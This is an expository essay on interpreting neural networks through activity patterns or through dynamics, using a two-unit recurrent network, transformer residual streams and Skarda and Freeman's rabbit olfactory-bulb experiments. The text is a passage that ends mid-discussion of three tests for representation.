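# Activity patterns or the dynamics that produce them: at which level should a neural network's internal states be interpreted?

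## What the question asks

A neural network consists of simple units that pass signals to one another. The units in a brain are nerve cells, while those in an artificial network are numbers that a program repeatedly recalculates. One way to explain what a network does is to start with its activity, looking at how strongly each unit fires at a given moment and which objects or events outside the network accompany that pattern. Another is to start with the process that turns the activity at one moment into the activity at the next.

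Researchers have disagreed about this choice for about forty years. In the 1980s Christine Skarda and Walter Freeman argued that the brain's activity patterns represent nothing and that a self-organising process explains behaviour. Researchers now have a similar disagreement about language models. According to *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026), most current methods examine static representations, identify patterns of attention or intervene on single components. Other researchers start from how the activity changes, or from the parameters that determine how it changes. The choice matters most when somebody claims that a model knows a fact or believes it is being tested, because any such claim depends on an interpretation of something inside the model.

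### A network with two units

The plainest case is a recurrent network, one whose activity at each time step feeds into the next. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, define such a network by its update rule:

h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here h_t lists the values of all the units at step t, x_t is the input that arrives at that step, and F is a function that stays the same throughout. Suppose there are only two units, u and v. Each takes its own last value, subtracts the other's, and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The input reaches u alone:

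u_t = tanh(u_(t−1) − v_(t−1) + x_t)

v_t = tanh(v_(t−1) − u_(t−1))

Start both units at zero, give an input of 0.5 at the first step and nothing afterwards.

| Step | Input | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.70 |

Each row, such as (0.43, −0.43), is an activity pattern, which is a vector of all the units' values at one moment. In artificial networks, it is usually called an activation vector. With one axis for each unit, every possible pattern is a point in a plane, which is this network's state space (a thousand units would need a thousand axes). The four rows in order form a trajectory, the path of the state through that space.

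The rule is the pair of equations. It does not appear in the table, and it covers starting points that the network may never visit. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction with a pendulum, whose state consists of its position and velocity. One swing traces one path through the plane of those two quantities. Showing the dynamics requires an arrow at every point of the plane, giving the direction in which that state would change next.

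### Fixed points and attractors

After three more steps, the two-unit network almost stops changing, at about (0.96, −0.96). This is a fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. It is also an attractor, because the network returns to it after a small disturbance. There is a mirror-image attractor at (−0.96, 0.96). The starting state (0, 0) is also a fixed point, because the network would stay there without any input, but it is unstable. Even the slightest difference between the units grows, although a nudge that raises both equally dies out at once. A fixed point that is stable in some directions and unstable in others is called a saddle point.

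With two attractors and a saddle between them, the network works as a one-bit memory. The input of 0.5 lasted a single step, but the state preserves its sign until a strong enough negative input (below about −3.8) moves the network to the other attractor. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative of this network, the one-bit flip-flop, as its standard small example. The trained networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues solved a three-bit version with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, and saddle points that directed the state between them.

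An attractor can also be a set of states. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained recurrent networks to judge whether a review was favourable and found a line of nearly stable points in state space. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the line and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words left it roughly where it was. The state's position along the line was therefore a running total of the evidence.

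Close to a fixed point h*, a much simpler rule can stand in for the full one:

h_t ≈ h* + J (h_(t−1) − h*)

The linear approximation uses the Jacobian, J, a table of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit one step later. In the two-unit network, J at (0, 0) doubles the gap between u and v at each step. At either attractor, J shrinks a disturbance of that gap to about a sixth of its size. The approximation therefore shows which fixed points attract nearby states and which repel them, but it quickly becomes inaccurate with distance from the fixed point. Between steps 2 and 3, the gap grew from 0.86 to 1.40, where doubling would have given 1.73. Vyas and colleagues warn that good approximations of this kind tend to be local.

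One can find the fixed points of a two-dimensional system with a pocket calculator, but finding them in a network with hundreds of units requires a search. The researchers who studied the review-reading networks needed one even though they had access to every weight. They had a computer minimise the distance between a state and its successor, starting from many different states, and collected about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture.

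### How a transformer fits

Most language models are transformers, which do not apply one rule repeatedly in quite this way. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as adding its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Components called attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, and another component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately.

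Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes this as

x^(ℓ+1) = x^ℓ + f^ℓ(x^ℓ)

where ℓ counts layers. It has the form of an update rule, with depth in the place of time. The term that the layer adds, f^ℓ(x^ℓ), is the displacement, the difference between the residual stream at one layer and at the next.

The state also moves as the model writes, because each new token is added to the text and all the layers run again. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls the path of one token's vector through the layers a vertical trajectory. Its horizontal trajectory stays at one layer and follows the newest token's vector as the text grows.

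The vocabulary of attractors applies to these two paths only with some care. Along the vertical path, each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the run ends after somewhere between 6 and about 100 layers. An attractor in the strict sense describes long-run behavior, which a run of fixed length doesn't have, so Farid uses finite-time versions of the notion instead. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) reports "attractor-like dynamics" in the lower layers of a transformer, and the qualifier "like" is needed for the same reason. Along the horizontal path, the weights stay the same, but the full state is the entire text so far, which gets longer with each token and can never return to an earlier value. Loops or attractors in generated text are therefore patterns in the last stretch of tokens.

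### What "the dynamics" can refer to

Someone who says that the dynamics explain a network's behaviour may have any of three things in mind.

In neuroscience, "dynamics" usually means run-time dynamics, or how a network's state changes under its update rule while the network is running. Vyas and colleagues define a neural population's dynamics this way and explicitly leave out changes in the synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

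Others mean the weights, the numbers that fix the update rule. In the two-unit network, these are the factors of 1 and −1 by which each unit multiplies its own last value and the other's. The weights stay constant while the network runs, and they determine the trajectory it follows from any given state and input.

"Dynamics" can also refer to training, the process that set the weights. Training is itself a dynamical system. Its state is the full list of weights, perhaps billions of them, and each step shifts them slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error on a sample of data. The two-unit network was not trained, because its weights were stipulated. Farid describes three "clocks" for a language model, which count layers, training steps and generated tokens. The layer and token clocks both belong to run-time dynamics, during which the weights don't change.

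Distinguishing the dynamics of training from those of the running network prevents some false disagreements. Two networks with identical weights will do the same thing from the same state and input, even if they were trained differently. An account of training can therefore explain why a network has its update rule, but it doesn't compete with a description of what that rule does next. The distinction is not always sharp, however. Farid points to work on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For simple regression problems, one layer of a simplified transformer with frozen weights can carry out a step of the same error-reducing procedure that training uses. In a brain, synapses change while the animal is active, so "fixed weights" is at best a good approximation over short periods.

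### Probes, components and dictionaries

A readout is any method for inferring from a network's activity patterns what the network represents. A representation is an activity pattern that someone takes to stand for something, usually because the pattern carries information that the system uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require at least that the pattern correspond appropriately to some feature of the input.

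The simplest readout is a probe. A researcher collects activation vectors from, say, a thousand true and a thousand false sentences and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the vectors carry information about truth, or about something correlated with truth in those sentences. The researcher cannot tell from the probe alone whether the network uses that information.

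Principal component analysis finds, without using labels, the direction in state space along which activity patterns vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In the review-reading networks, two or three such directions covered about 90% of the variation across 1,000 test reviews, so a two-dimensional plot lost little information. The researchers then plotted trajectories and fixed points in that plane, which revealed the line attractor. The method uses only activity patterns, yet it helped them study dynamics, so a researcher's tools are a poor guide to whether they favor interpreting patterns or dynamics.

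A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will match one concept a person can recognise, even where no single unit does. They dispute how much the dictionary adds. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the model's computations can be described just as sparsely using individual neurons in MLP layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes features for distress and for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it), and how they were reused as probes on other transcripts.

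Sparse autoencoders normally process one token at a time, and even a short transcript can activate thousands of features. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before applying the autoencoder. In one test, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The strongest token-level features related to digits and arithmetic. The averaged version identified wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what a reader would want to know. But averaging discards the order of the tokens, so this method also interprets states and leaves out how one leads to the next.

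### Why Marr's levels do not decide it

Neuroscience has a well-known scheme for sorting explanations, which one might expect to settle the question. The vision researcher David Marr had grown dissatisfied with recordings from single nerve cells. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), he argued that finding a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother would prove the cell exists, but would not explain why it exists or how other cells could give rise to it. Marr asked "at what level of description should such explanations be sought", and distinguished three levels. An example from He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) is a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it uses a notation for numbers and a procedure for adding them, such as decimal digits and carrying. At the implementation level, it uses gears or silicon circuits.

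Researchers put the same things on different levels, which complicates the question. Versteeg and colleagues place dynamics at the algorithmic level and recorded activity at the implementation level, so they treat activity as evidence for discovering the dynamics. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, list "representational trajectories" under implementation, next to neurons and circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the multiplications and the weights at the implementation level, and their middle level covers both representation and algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) splits that middle level into the study of representations and the study of algorithms.

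Marr's scheme does not settle whether to interpret activity patterns or dynamics, because both can belong to its middle, algorithmic level. That level includes a notation and a procedure, and the scheme ranks neither above the other. The two depend on each other. Carrying, for example, works for decimal digits but makes no sense for Roman numerals. People who read activity patterns can say they are recovering the notation, while those who study the flow of states can say they are recovering the procedure.

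There are four main positions. Supporters of self-organised dynamics, following Skarda and Freeman, hold that the process explains behaviour and that the patterns represent nothing. Those who read activity patterns hold that the patterns carry content which the network uses, and that a good readout can identify it. A third group accepts that patterns represent, but holds that the dynamics create them and that their content depends on how the network reaches them and what they lead to. A fourth group starts from the weights and how the network learned them, for instance through parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simpler parts.

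## The case for self-organised dynamics

The view that the process explains behaviour and the patterns represent nothing came out of twelve years of recordings from the olfactory system of rabbits and cats. Walter Freeman ran the laboratory in Berkeley, and the philosopher Christine Skarda worked with him on what the recordings implied. Freeman at first accepted representation, and in *A Physiological Hypothesis of Perception* (1981) he described the brain as an object that makes "representations of the outside world" within itself, in the form of short bursts of energy. Four years later, in *Spatial EEG Patterns, Non-linear Dynamics and Perception*, Freeman and Skarda (1985) formally retracted the word. The experiments behind the retraction are the strongest part of their case.

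### What the electrodes recorded

Smells reach a rabbit's brain through the olfactory bulb. About 40 million receptor cells in the nose send fibres to each bulb, where some 150,000 excitatory neurons, the mitral cells, pass activity on to the olfactory cortex. Mitral cells also excite a much larger population of inhibitory neurons, the granule cells, which inhibit them in return. This loop makes the bulb oscillate roughly 35 to 90 times a second. The granule cells lose their input as they inhibit the mitral cells, which lets the mitral cells recover and start the cycle again. An electrode on the bulb's surface records the oscillation as an electroencephalogram (EEG), a voltage that reflects the average activity of the cells beneath the electrode. An activity pattern in these experiments is therefore a list of local averages, one per electrode.

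Freeman and Skarda describe four experiments. In the first, ten fine wires in the bulb picked up the firing of nearby cells, but the researchers found no link between that firing and the odour. They then laid grids of about 60 electrodes on the bulbs of untrained animals. Each animal had its own recognisable pattern, which none of up to 24 odours changed consistently. A difference appeared only once an odour mattered to the animal. When the researchers followed an odour with an electric shock, the pattern during the odour differed from the pattern just before it in all six rabbits. By the third session that difference had gone, and the whole pattern had settled into a new form. Further odours, in the fourth and seventh sessions, had the same effect. In the tenth session the researchers brought back the first odour, again with the shock, and another new pattern appeared instead of the old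 one.

The later arguments rest mainly on the fourth experiment. Five thirsty rabbits each had a grid of 64 electrodes over about a fifth of the left olfactory bulb. They received water two seconds after one odour but never after another, and four of the five learned to lick in response to the first and only sniff in response to the second. Training ran for 18 sessions in three stages. In the first stage, odour A was rewarded with water and odour B was not. In the second, a new odour, C, replaced A as the rewarded odour. In the third, A returned as the unrewarded odour.

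Each sniff produced a burst of oscillation, which the researchers measured for 76 milliseconds. All 64 electrodes recorded the same waveform, and only its amplitude differed between them. The researchers separated each recording into several component waveforms and a remainder, then tested every part for information about the odour. Their simplest test treated the 64 amplitudes of a burst as a point in a 64-dimensional space. They found the average point for each odour, and counted a burst as correctly classified if it lay closer to its own odour's average than to the other odour's. This test is a readout, similar to the probes that researchers now train on language models.

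The odour could be identified only from the amplitudes of the largest waveform, not from the frequency of the oscillation or its timing across the bulb. Over all the sessions, fuller versions of the classifier got 73% of bursts right on average, compared with 33% for guessing. In the rabbit that failed to learn the task, bursts with an odour differed from bursts without one, but the classifier could not separate the two odours. Removing electrodes at random lowered the score gradually, and none mattered much more than the rest, so no small group of electrodes held the information. From this and the shared waveform, Skarda and Freeman (1987) concluded in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* that every neuron in the bulb takes part in recognising every odour.

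There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The researchers chose filter settings that raised the classification score, although classifiers fitted to one set of sessions did about as well on others. They also excluded bursts with a main frequency below 55 Hz because those showed no reproducible pattern. These made up about a fifth of the bursts before the test odours and nearly half of the bursts during them. The comparison between rabbits that could tell the odours apart and rabbits that could not depends on a single animal in the second group.

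It is also unclear whether the patterns corresponded to the odours or to the rabbits' responses. The rabbits licked after one odour and not after the other, so a pattern specific to an odour was also specific to a response. In a commentary printed with the 1987 paper, the brain researchers Michael Corner and André Noest suggested that the new patterns might carry information about what the animal does rather than what it smells. Skarda and Freeman replied that the patterns were as closely related to the response as to the odour. Each of the four successful rabbits had shown nine distinct patterns, including different patterns for the same odour at stages when it required different responses.

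When the researchers changed which odour brought water, the entire set of patterns appeared to change. Skarda and Freeman reported that this change was only 7% of the variance between sessions of the same stage, when the training stayed the same. The shift was systematic, since patterns stayed consistent across sessions within a stage and changed sharply between stages. But the claim that a new context remakes the whole repertoire rests here on this small shift.

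### What happens in one breath

To explain the patterns, Skarda and Freeman needed two kinds of attractor besides the fixed points of the two-unit network. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states, so a system that settles there repeats the same oscillation. A chaotic attractor is a bounded region in which the state keeps moving and never exactly repeats. The motion follows a fixed rule, but nearby starting states soon separate, so the activity looks random and nobody can predict it for long. They also needed the idea of a bifurcation, in which a small change in a parameter alters the system's attractors.

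The two-unit network can show a bifurcation. Leave out the input and multiply all the weights by a number k, the gain:

u_t = tanh(k(u_(t−1) − v_(t−1)))

v_t = tanh(k(v_(t−1) − u_(t−1)))

Close to (0, 0), where tanh is almost a straight line, each step multiplies the gap between u and v by 2k. If k is below 0.5, the gap shrinks and the network always ends up at (0, 0). If k is above 0.5, the gap grows, (0, 0) becomes unstable, and two new attractors appear. Raising k past 0.5 therefore sends the network to one of these attractors, depending on which unit was slightly ahead. Lowering k below 0.5 again erases the gap. On Skarda and Freeman's account, the bulb goes through a more elaborate version of this with every breath.

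While the rabbit breathes out, the olfactory bulb is in a low-energy chaotic state that it cannot sustain alone. The bulb and the olfactory cortex both go silent if surgery isolates them from each other and from the rest of the brain. The model therefore couples them in a loop, with a third area between them, and the feedback keeps the activity from ever settling.

Breathing in sends a surge of input from the nose to the mitral cells of the olfactory bulb. The surge excites the cells and also raises their gain, because their collective response curve is S-shaped and steepest somewhat above its resting level. Past a threshold, the whole bulb bifurcates into a strong, regular oscillation. Freeman and Skarda estimate that this change spreads across the bulb in about 2.5 milliseconds. The mitral cells then respond to one another instead of to input from the nose.

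Learning determines which oscillation appears. When an odour comes with a reward, mitral cells that fire together strengthen their connections and form a cell assembly, an idea from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Skarda and Freeman guess that an assembly includes 1 to 5% of the cells. In their model, strengthening the connections by 25 to 40% makes the bulb 40,000 times as sensitive to the odour. A later sniff may reach only some of the relevant receptors, but this is enough to excite the assembly, which moves the bulb into the basin of one limit cycle, the set of states from which the bulb settles into that cycle. Each learned odour has its own limit cycle, with its own distribution of amplitudes across the bulb, and so does the everyday background smell. Breathing out lowers the gain again and all the limit cycles vanish, which leaves the bulb free to respond to the next sniff.

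An unfamiliar odour has no limit cycle, so the bulb goes into a more energetic chaotic state. Skarda and Freeman call this an "I don't know" state and identify it with the irregular bursts that the classifier could not use. If nothing follows the odour, the animal gets used to it. The irregular activity is useful if a reward follows, because it makes many cells fire together without repeating an established pattern. The connections between these cells strengthen and can produce a new limit cycle. The bulb doesn't need to search a memory, because every learned attractor is available on each inhalation.

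This account is elegant, but parts of it go well beyond the recordings. At 60 Hz, a window of 76 milliseconds holds fewer than five cycles. That is very little evidence of a limit cycle, which, like any attractor, is defined by its long-run behaviour. Freeman and Skarda say only that a burst approaches one before exhalation cuts it short. They also concede in a footnote that their first estimates of the activity's dimension, between 4 and 6, do not fit a strict limit cycle, which has a dimension of 1. The simulation that produced realistic chaotic EEGs treated each population of cells as a single unit with no spatial structure, so it could not produce the amplitude patterns that identify odours. A separate model with 64 coupled oscillators had spatial structure but no chaos. No single simulation had combined the two, and the full mechanism was still a hypothesis.

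### From the model to the denial of representation

Freeman, in *Self-organizing Brain Dynamics*, a paper on how brains control muscles, later described the picture that he was rejecting. Receptors turn a stimulus into impulses that signify the features of an object. The brain binds these symbols into a representation, stores it, and retrieves it to compare with new ones. Nothing in the model of the bulb corresponds to the storing, the retrieving or the comparing. The argument from there to the conclusion that the patterns represent nothing has four premises, spread over the papers of 1985 and 1987:

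- The pattern that follows an odour depends on the animal's training and present state as well as on the odour.
- No two occurrences of a pattern are identical.
- The bulb generates the pattern from its own connections, and the odour only selects it.
- Attractors and their basins are enough to explain what the animal does.

Skarda and Freeman infer that any meaning a pattern has is "embedded in the self-organized matrix of the entire brain". In their view, an observer who isolates one pattern and assigns it a meaning is describing his own knowledge of the experiment. Freeman and Skarda had earlier written that the referents and meanings of representations are always in the brain of the observer, who has access to both the odour and the EEG.

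There is good evidence that activity patterns depend on context. The shock experiment showed this most clearly: when the first odour was reintroduced in the tenth session, its old pattern did not return. In *Follow your nose*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Washington, Sterrett found that several aspects of a mouse's surroundings affect activity as early as the bulb, and that the firing of bulb neurons varies with sniffing. But Sterrett describes these neurons as *encoding* the sniffing, so the finding does little to settle whether the patterns represent anything. The word "bank" has a meaning even though that meaning varies between sentences. Similarly, a pattern that changes when an odour stops predicting water could stand for the odour together with its current significance.

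The point about variation has a similar weakness. If the patterns had nothing in common from one sniff to the next, no classifier could have sorted them. In the commentary *Chaos, symbols, and connectionism*, the computer scientist Barnden (1987) argued that the rest of the brain might extract the stable part of each pattern and use that as a symbol. Alternatively, one could allow symbols to be a little fuzzy. For Barnden, the important property of symbols is that a system can build structures out of them and compare them, and neither requires every copy to be exact.

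Skarda and Freeman reasonably answered that logic is well understood for symbols that keep the same meaning wherever they occur, but that nobody had a model of logical operations on symbols that change with their context. If the patterns cannot do what symbols do in a theory of reasoning, calling them symbols adds nothing and encourages people to look for the wrong mechanisms. This argument counts against symbols in the strict sense, but not against representations in the weaker sense of patterns that carry information the system uses, because a pattern can do that without taking part in logical operations. Skarda and Freeman do not clearly separate the two senses. They list symbols, schemata, codes and maps together as examples of representation, then reject them all at once.

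Skarda and Freeman's own description of the bulb comes close to meeting the weaker definition. They write that any fifth of its output is enough to convey "all that the bulb has to say", and they call the global pattern a cause of licking. So the pattern carries information about the odour, and later stages act on it. The evidence for the second claim is incomplete, because the researchers recorded the patterns but never altered one to see whether the rabbit would then lick at the wrong odour. Donald Perkel, a theoretical neurobiologist, asked in another commentary how the rest of the brain could read the identity of an odour from such a volatile pattern, and they answered that nobody yet knew. The missing explanation is as much of a problem for a theory in which each burst tips the next area into a new state as for one in which the next area reads the pattern.

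Freeman and Skarda use the premise that the bulb generates its own patterns to argue against the idea of a "search image", a stored pattern that the brain compares with each incoming smell. They argue that the burst comes after the stimulus, so it cannot have helped to select itself, and that searching every stored template would take too long, given how fast animals react to unfamiliar odours. This is persuasive against stored templates, at least if the brain has to search them one by one. It does not rule out the possibility that a pattern which arises after the stimulus then stands for that stimulus in its effects on the olfactory cortex.

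Barnden objected to the last premise, that attractors suffice. A running computer program can also be described entirely at the level of its electronics, with no mention of symbols, so the existence of a symbol-free description doesn't show that there are no symbols. Skarda and Freeman replied that their claim was about how the bulb is organised as a system, with no central processor and no rules that operate on stored tokens, and not about the brain's hardware. This reply preserves the contrast with the digital computer, but it gives no reason to prefer "attractor" to "representation" when both terms may apply to the same burst, one describing how it arises and the other what information it gives the rest of the brain.

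Most biologists would agree that self-organising processes bring an animal, flexibly, to some end state in its dealings with the world. This describes one important side of living behaviour, but other sides may still call for talk of representation, and denying that they do requires a separate argument. Freeman and Skarda offered one in *Representations* (1990). They observed that biologists had traditionally done without the term and spoken instead of "receptor fields" and "commands", words that suggest a process rather than symbolic content. This is weak evidence, because a command is usually a command to do something in particular, so the word also suggests content.

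Generalising from the olfactory bulb to the rest of the mind is also a large step. Skarda and Freeman admitted that their model covered only the instant recognition of a smell, with no attention or comparison over time. Freeman nevertheless later called olfaction the prototype for all other perceptual systems, and he reported in *Spatial phase cones in gamma EEGs* that amplitude patterns emerged after training in other sensory areas of the rabbit's cortex too. Perkel had suspected that smell might be special, because vision and touch have orderly maps of the visual field or the body and smell does not. Barwich, Firestein and Dietrich (2024) instead use the olfactory system as a model to question how widely the idea of cortical maps applies, so whether smell is the exception or the rule is still disputed.

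### The steam governor

The best-known argument of this family involves no brain at all. Tim van Gelder (1995), in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, considered how to keep a steam engine running at a constant speed. A computational solution would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. James Watt's governor does none of this. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms, which swing outwards as it speeds up, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve. The angle θ of the arms obeys

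d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where ω is the speed of the engine, n the gearing, l the length of the arms, g gravity and r friction. The angle affects the speed through the valve while the speed affects the angle through the spindle, at every moment. Van Gelder argued that "representation" is too crude a word for two quantities that continuously determine each other, and that cognition might work in the same way.

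When the arms hold a steady angle, the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²), so the angle determines the speed exactly. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind and the match is only approximate. An opponent can reply that the angle still carries information about the speed and that the valve opens or closes because of the angle. By the weaker definition, the governor therefore has a representation, though a very simple one. Perhaps that only shows that the definition is too broad, since we learn little about a brain by applying a term that also fits a steam engine. But the example shows control without representation, as van Gelder wanted, only if one already accepts a stricter notion of representation.

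### How the claims have fared

The claim about chaos was the most striking, and it has held up poorly. Its main support was an estimate of the dimension of the resting EEG. The method takes many points from a recording and counts how many pairs lie within a distance r of each other. For small r the count grows roughly as r^D, where D is 1 for points along a curve and 2 for points on a surface. Random noise gives no low, stable value of D, so Skarda and Freeman took their estimates of between 4 and 7 as a sign of chaos. At the time, Alan Garfinkel, an otherwise sympathetic commentator, warned of fallacious calculations of this kind, and the mathematician René Thom objected that such measures are unreliable when there is noise. James Theiler and Paul Rapp (1996) re-examined human scalp recordings and found that an apparent low dimension arose because samples taken very close together in time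 resemble each other. Their result removes much of the reason to trust early estimates of this sort, although it does not bear directly on recordings from a rabbit's olfactory bulb.

Whether the bulb needs chaos is a separate question. Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of neural networks, responded to the paper with a counterexample. He and Gail Carpenter had proved that one of their networks, which had no chaos in it, could keep learning to recognise new patterns without losing old ones. Skarda and Freeman objected that the network's wiring was unlike the bulb's. They also conceded that a steady state with added noise might work as well, and that they had no proof that chaos is essential. This concession barely weakens the argument about representation, because an odour could select a learned attractor just as well from a noisy background as from a chaotic one.

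The physiology fits the model less well, though to their credit Skarda and Freeman said in advance what could falsify it. The model needed periglomerular cells, in the outer layer of the bulb, to excite each other and the mitral cells, and Skarda and Freeman cited indirect evidence for and against this. It also needed inhibitory cells to inhibit one another. Todd Pressler and Ben Strowbridge (2006) found that Blanes cells, one of the types Skarda and Freeman had proposed for this role, inhibit granule cells, which meets part of this requirement. Finally, the model needed mitral cells to excite each other across the bulb, because the cell assemblies consist of such connections. The evidence on this looks unfavourable, since Nathaniel Urban and Bert Sakmann (2002) found mutual excitation in mice only between mitral cells that share a glomerulus, one of the small clusters where fibres from the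 nose arrive. They found inhibition between mitral cells of different glomeruli. Excitatory cells in the olfactory cortex connect with each other over long distances, so if assemblies of this kind exist, they are more likely to be there.

Later work has given more support to the idea that an odour has no fixed pattern. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded from the same neurons in mice for weeks. On any one day a classifier could identify odours from the neurons' firing, but the accuracy of a classifier trained on the first day had fallen almost to chance after 32 days, because the neurons' responses to the same odours had gradually changed. The drift continued even when the mice were taught to fear an odour, but it was slower for odours they smelled every day.

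This drift should not happen if the brain stores one permanent pattern per odour, so the result gives Skarda and Freeman some support. It does not support their model in particular. In their rabbits, the patterns stayed stable for months unless training gave an odour a new significance, whereas the patterns in mice drift without such training. Both findings may be correct, because the rabbit recordings averaged over many cells in the bulb, while the mouse study followed single cells one stage further on. But a limit cycle that kept its own spatial pattern for as long as the animal remembered the odour would be as hard to reconcile with drift in the cortex as a stored template would. The daily classifiers still worked, so the patterns carried information about the odour throughout, even as its form changed. Any part of the mouse's brain that uses this information must therefore either change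 along with the patterns or depend on something that does not drift.

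## The case for reading activity patterns

Skarda and Freeman never altered the patterns in their rabbits, but other neuroscientists have altered neural activity in experiments on vision and memory. *Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini, 2018) uses the results to argue that representations have gone from being posits to being things that experimenters routinely observe and manipulate. Thomson and Piccinini reject the usual philosophical approach, which treats representations as things a theory posits and then asks whether the theory gives us reason to believe in them. They compare the change to the dispute over whether nerve fibres form a continuous network or belong to separate cells, which was settled by better stains and the electron microscope.

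For sensory representations, they add one condition to the working definition in the first section. The state must carry information that the system uses, and it must also belong to a range of similar states that correspond systematically to similar external conditions.

### Motion in the monkey's visual cortex

One of the best cases for reading activity patterns is area MT, a region of the primate visual cortex. Single-cell recordings show that almost every cell there responds most strongly to motion in one direction, and that cells tuned to similar directions lie together in columns. Activity in MT therefore carries information about motion, and similar patterns correspond to similar movements.

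To find out whether the monkeys use this information, researchers had to interfere with it. In the early 1990s, Salzman and colleagues passed a current through a single site in MT while monkeys judged which way something was moving. The monkeys' answers shifted towards the direction that the cells at that site responded to. A current that only disrupted the monkeys' vision would have made their answers less accurate, but would not be expected to shift them towards the direction predicted from the recordings. Newsome and Paré had earlier inactivated MT with a chemical, after which monkeys did much worse at judging motion but just as well at other visual tasks. If the chemical had damaged vision in general, the monkeys would have done worse at those tasks too.

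The rabbit experiments left it unclear whether the patterns corresponded to the odour or to the animal's response. Experiments on short-term memory in monkeys show how to separate the two. A spot flashes at a random place on a screen, and after a delay the monkey must look at where it was. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex stay active throughout the delay, each cell for particular locations of the spot. In a variant of the task, the monkey must sometimes look in the opposite direction, which separates the location of the spot from the direction of the eye movement. The activity of 59% of the cells corresponded to the location of the spot, and that of 25% to the direction of the movement.

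Thomson and Piccinini also give a general argument that such states must exist. Suppose that a stimulus X affects an animal's behaviour Z only through some internal state Y. A theorem of information theory then guarantees that

I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A monkey that looks at the right place after ten seconds of blank screen must have kept at least that much information inside it. This is correct, but Y can be any internal state, including the strengths of the synapses. The inequality alone does not put the information in the activity, and Thomson and Piccinini themselves say that long-term memories lie in synaptic weights. For short-term memory, the recordings have to do that work.

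A follower of Skarda and Freeman could accept all of these measurements and still reject the word "representation". Thomson and Piccinini accept that representations are states of dynamical systems, closely coupled to the body and its surroundings. The remaining dispute is whether a description without content would leave anything out. Thomson and Piccinini's example of binocular rivalry suggests that it would. When each eye is shown a different picture, such as a house and a face, most people see one for a few seconds and then the other, even if their behaviour stays the same. A system with two attractors could explain the alternation, but to say which picture the person is seeing now, one has to know which pattern goes with which picture.

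### Three tests for a representation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a similar list of conditions for artificial networks from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Let h(x) be the activity pattern that an input x produces, and let Z be a property of the input, such as being a true sentence. The pattern represents Z if it passes three tests:

- The pattern carries information about Z. The mutual information I(h(x); Z) must be high enough for a probe to predict Z from h(x).
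- The network uses that information. If a researcher removes it from the pattern, the network does worse at its task.
- The pattern can misrepresent. If a researcher copies the information about Z from a run where it is present into a run on an input without Z, the network becomes more likely to treat that input as having Z.

The last test is whether an internal state can be mistaken, which separates representing something from merely being an effect of it. Smoke is evidence of fire, but it cannot be mistaken about fire. Thomson and Piccinini describe an experiment that gave an animal a false memory. Researchers tagged the cells that were active while the animal explored a chamber, then later reactivated those cells with light while shocking the animal in a different chamber. When the animal was returned to the first chamber, it froze, although it had never been hurt there.

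The two-unit network from the first section passes all three tests. Suppose its input is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, and a lamp lights whenever u is greater than v. The network settles into either (0.96, −0.96) or (−0.96, 0.96), which gives one bit of information about the input. If we reset both units to zero, they stay there and the lamp stays off, so it matches the input's sign only half the time. If we copy the state from a run with negative input into a run with positive input, the lamp goes off as though the input had been negative. We can run these tests without knowing about attractors, although the attractors explain why the network still holds the bit a thousand steps later.

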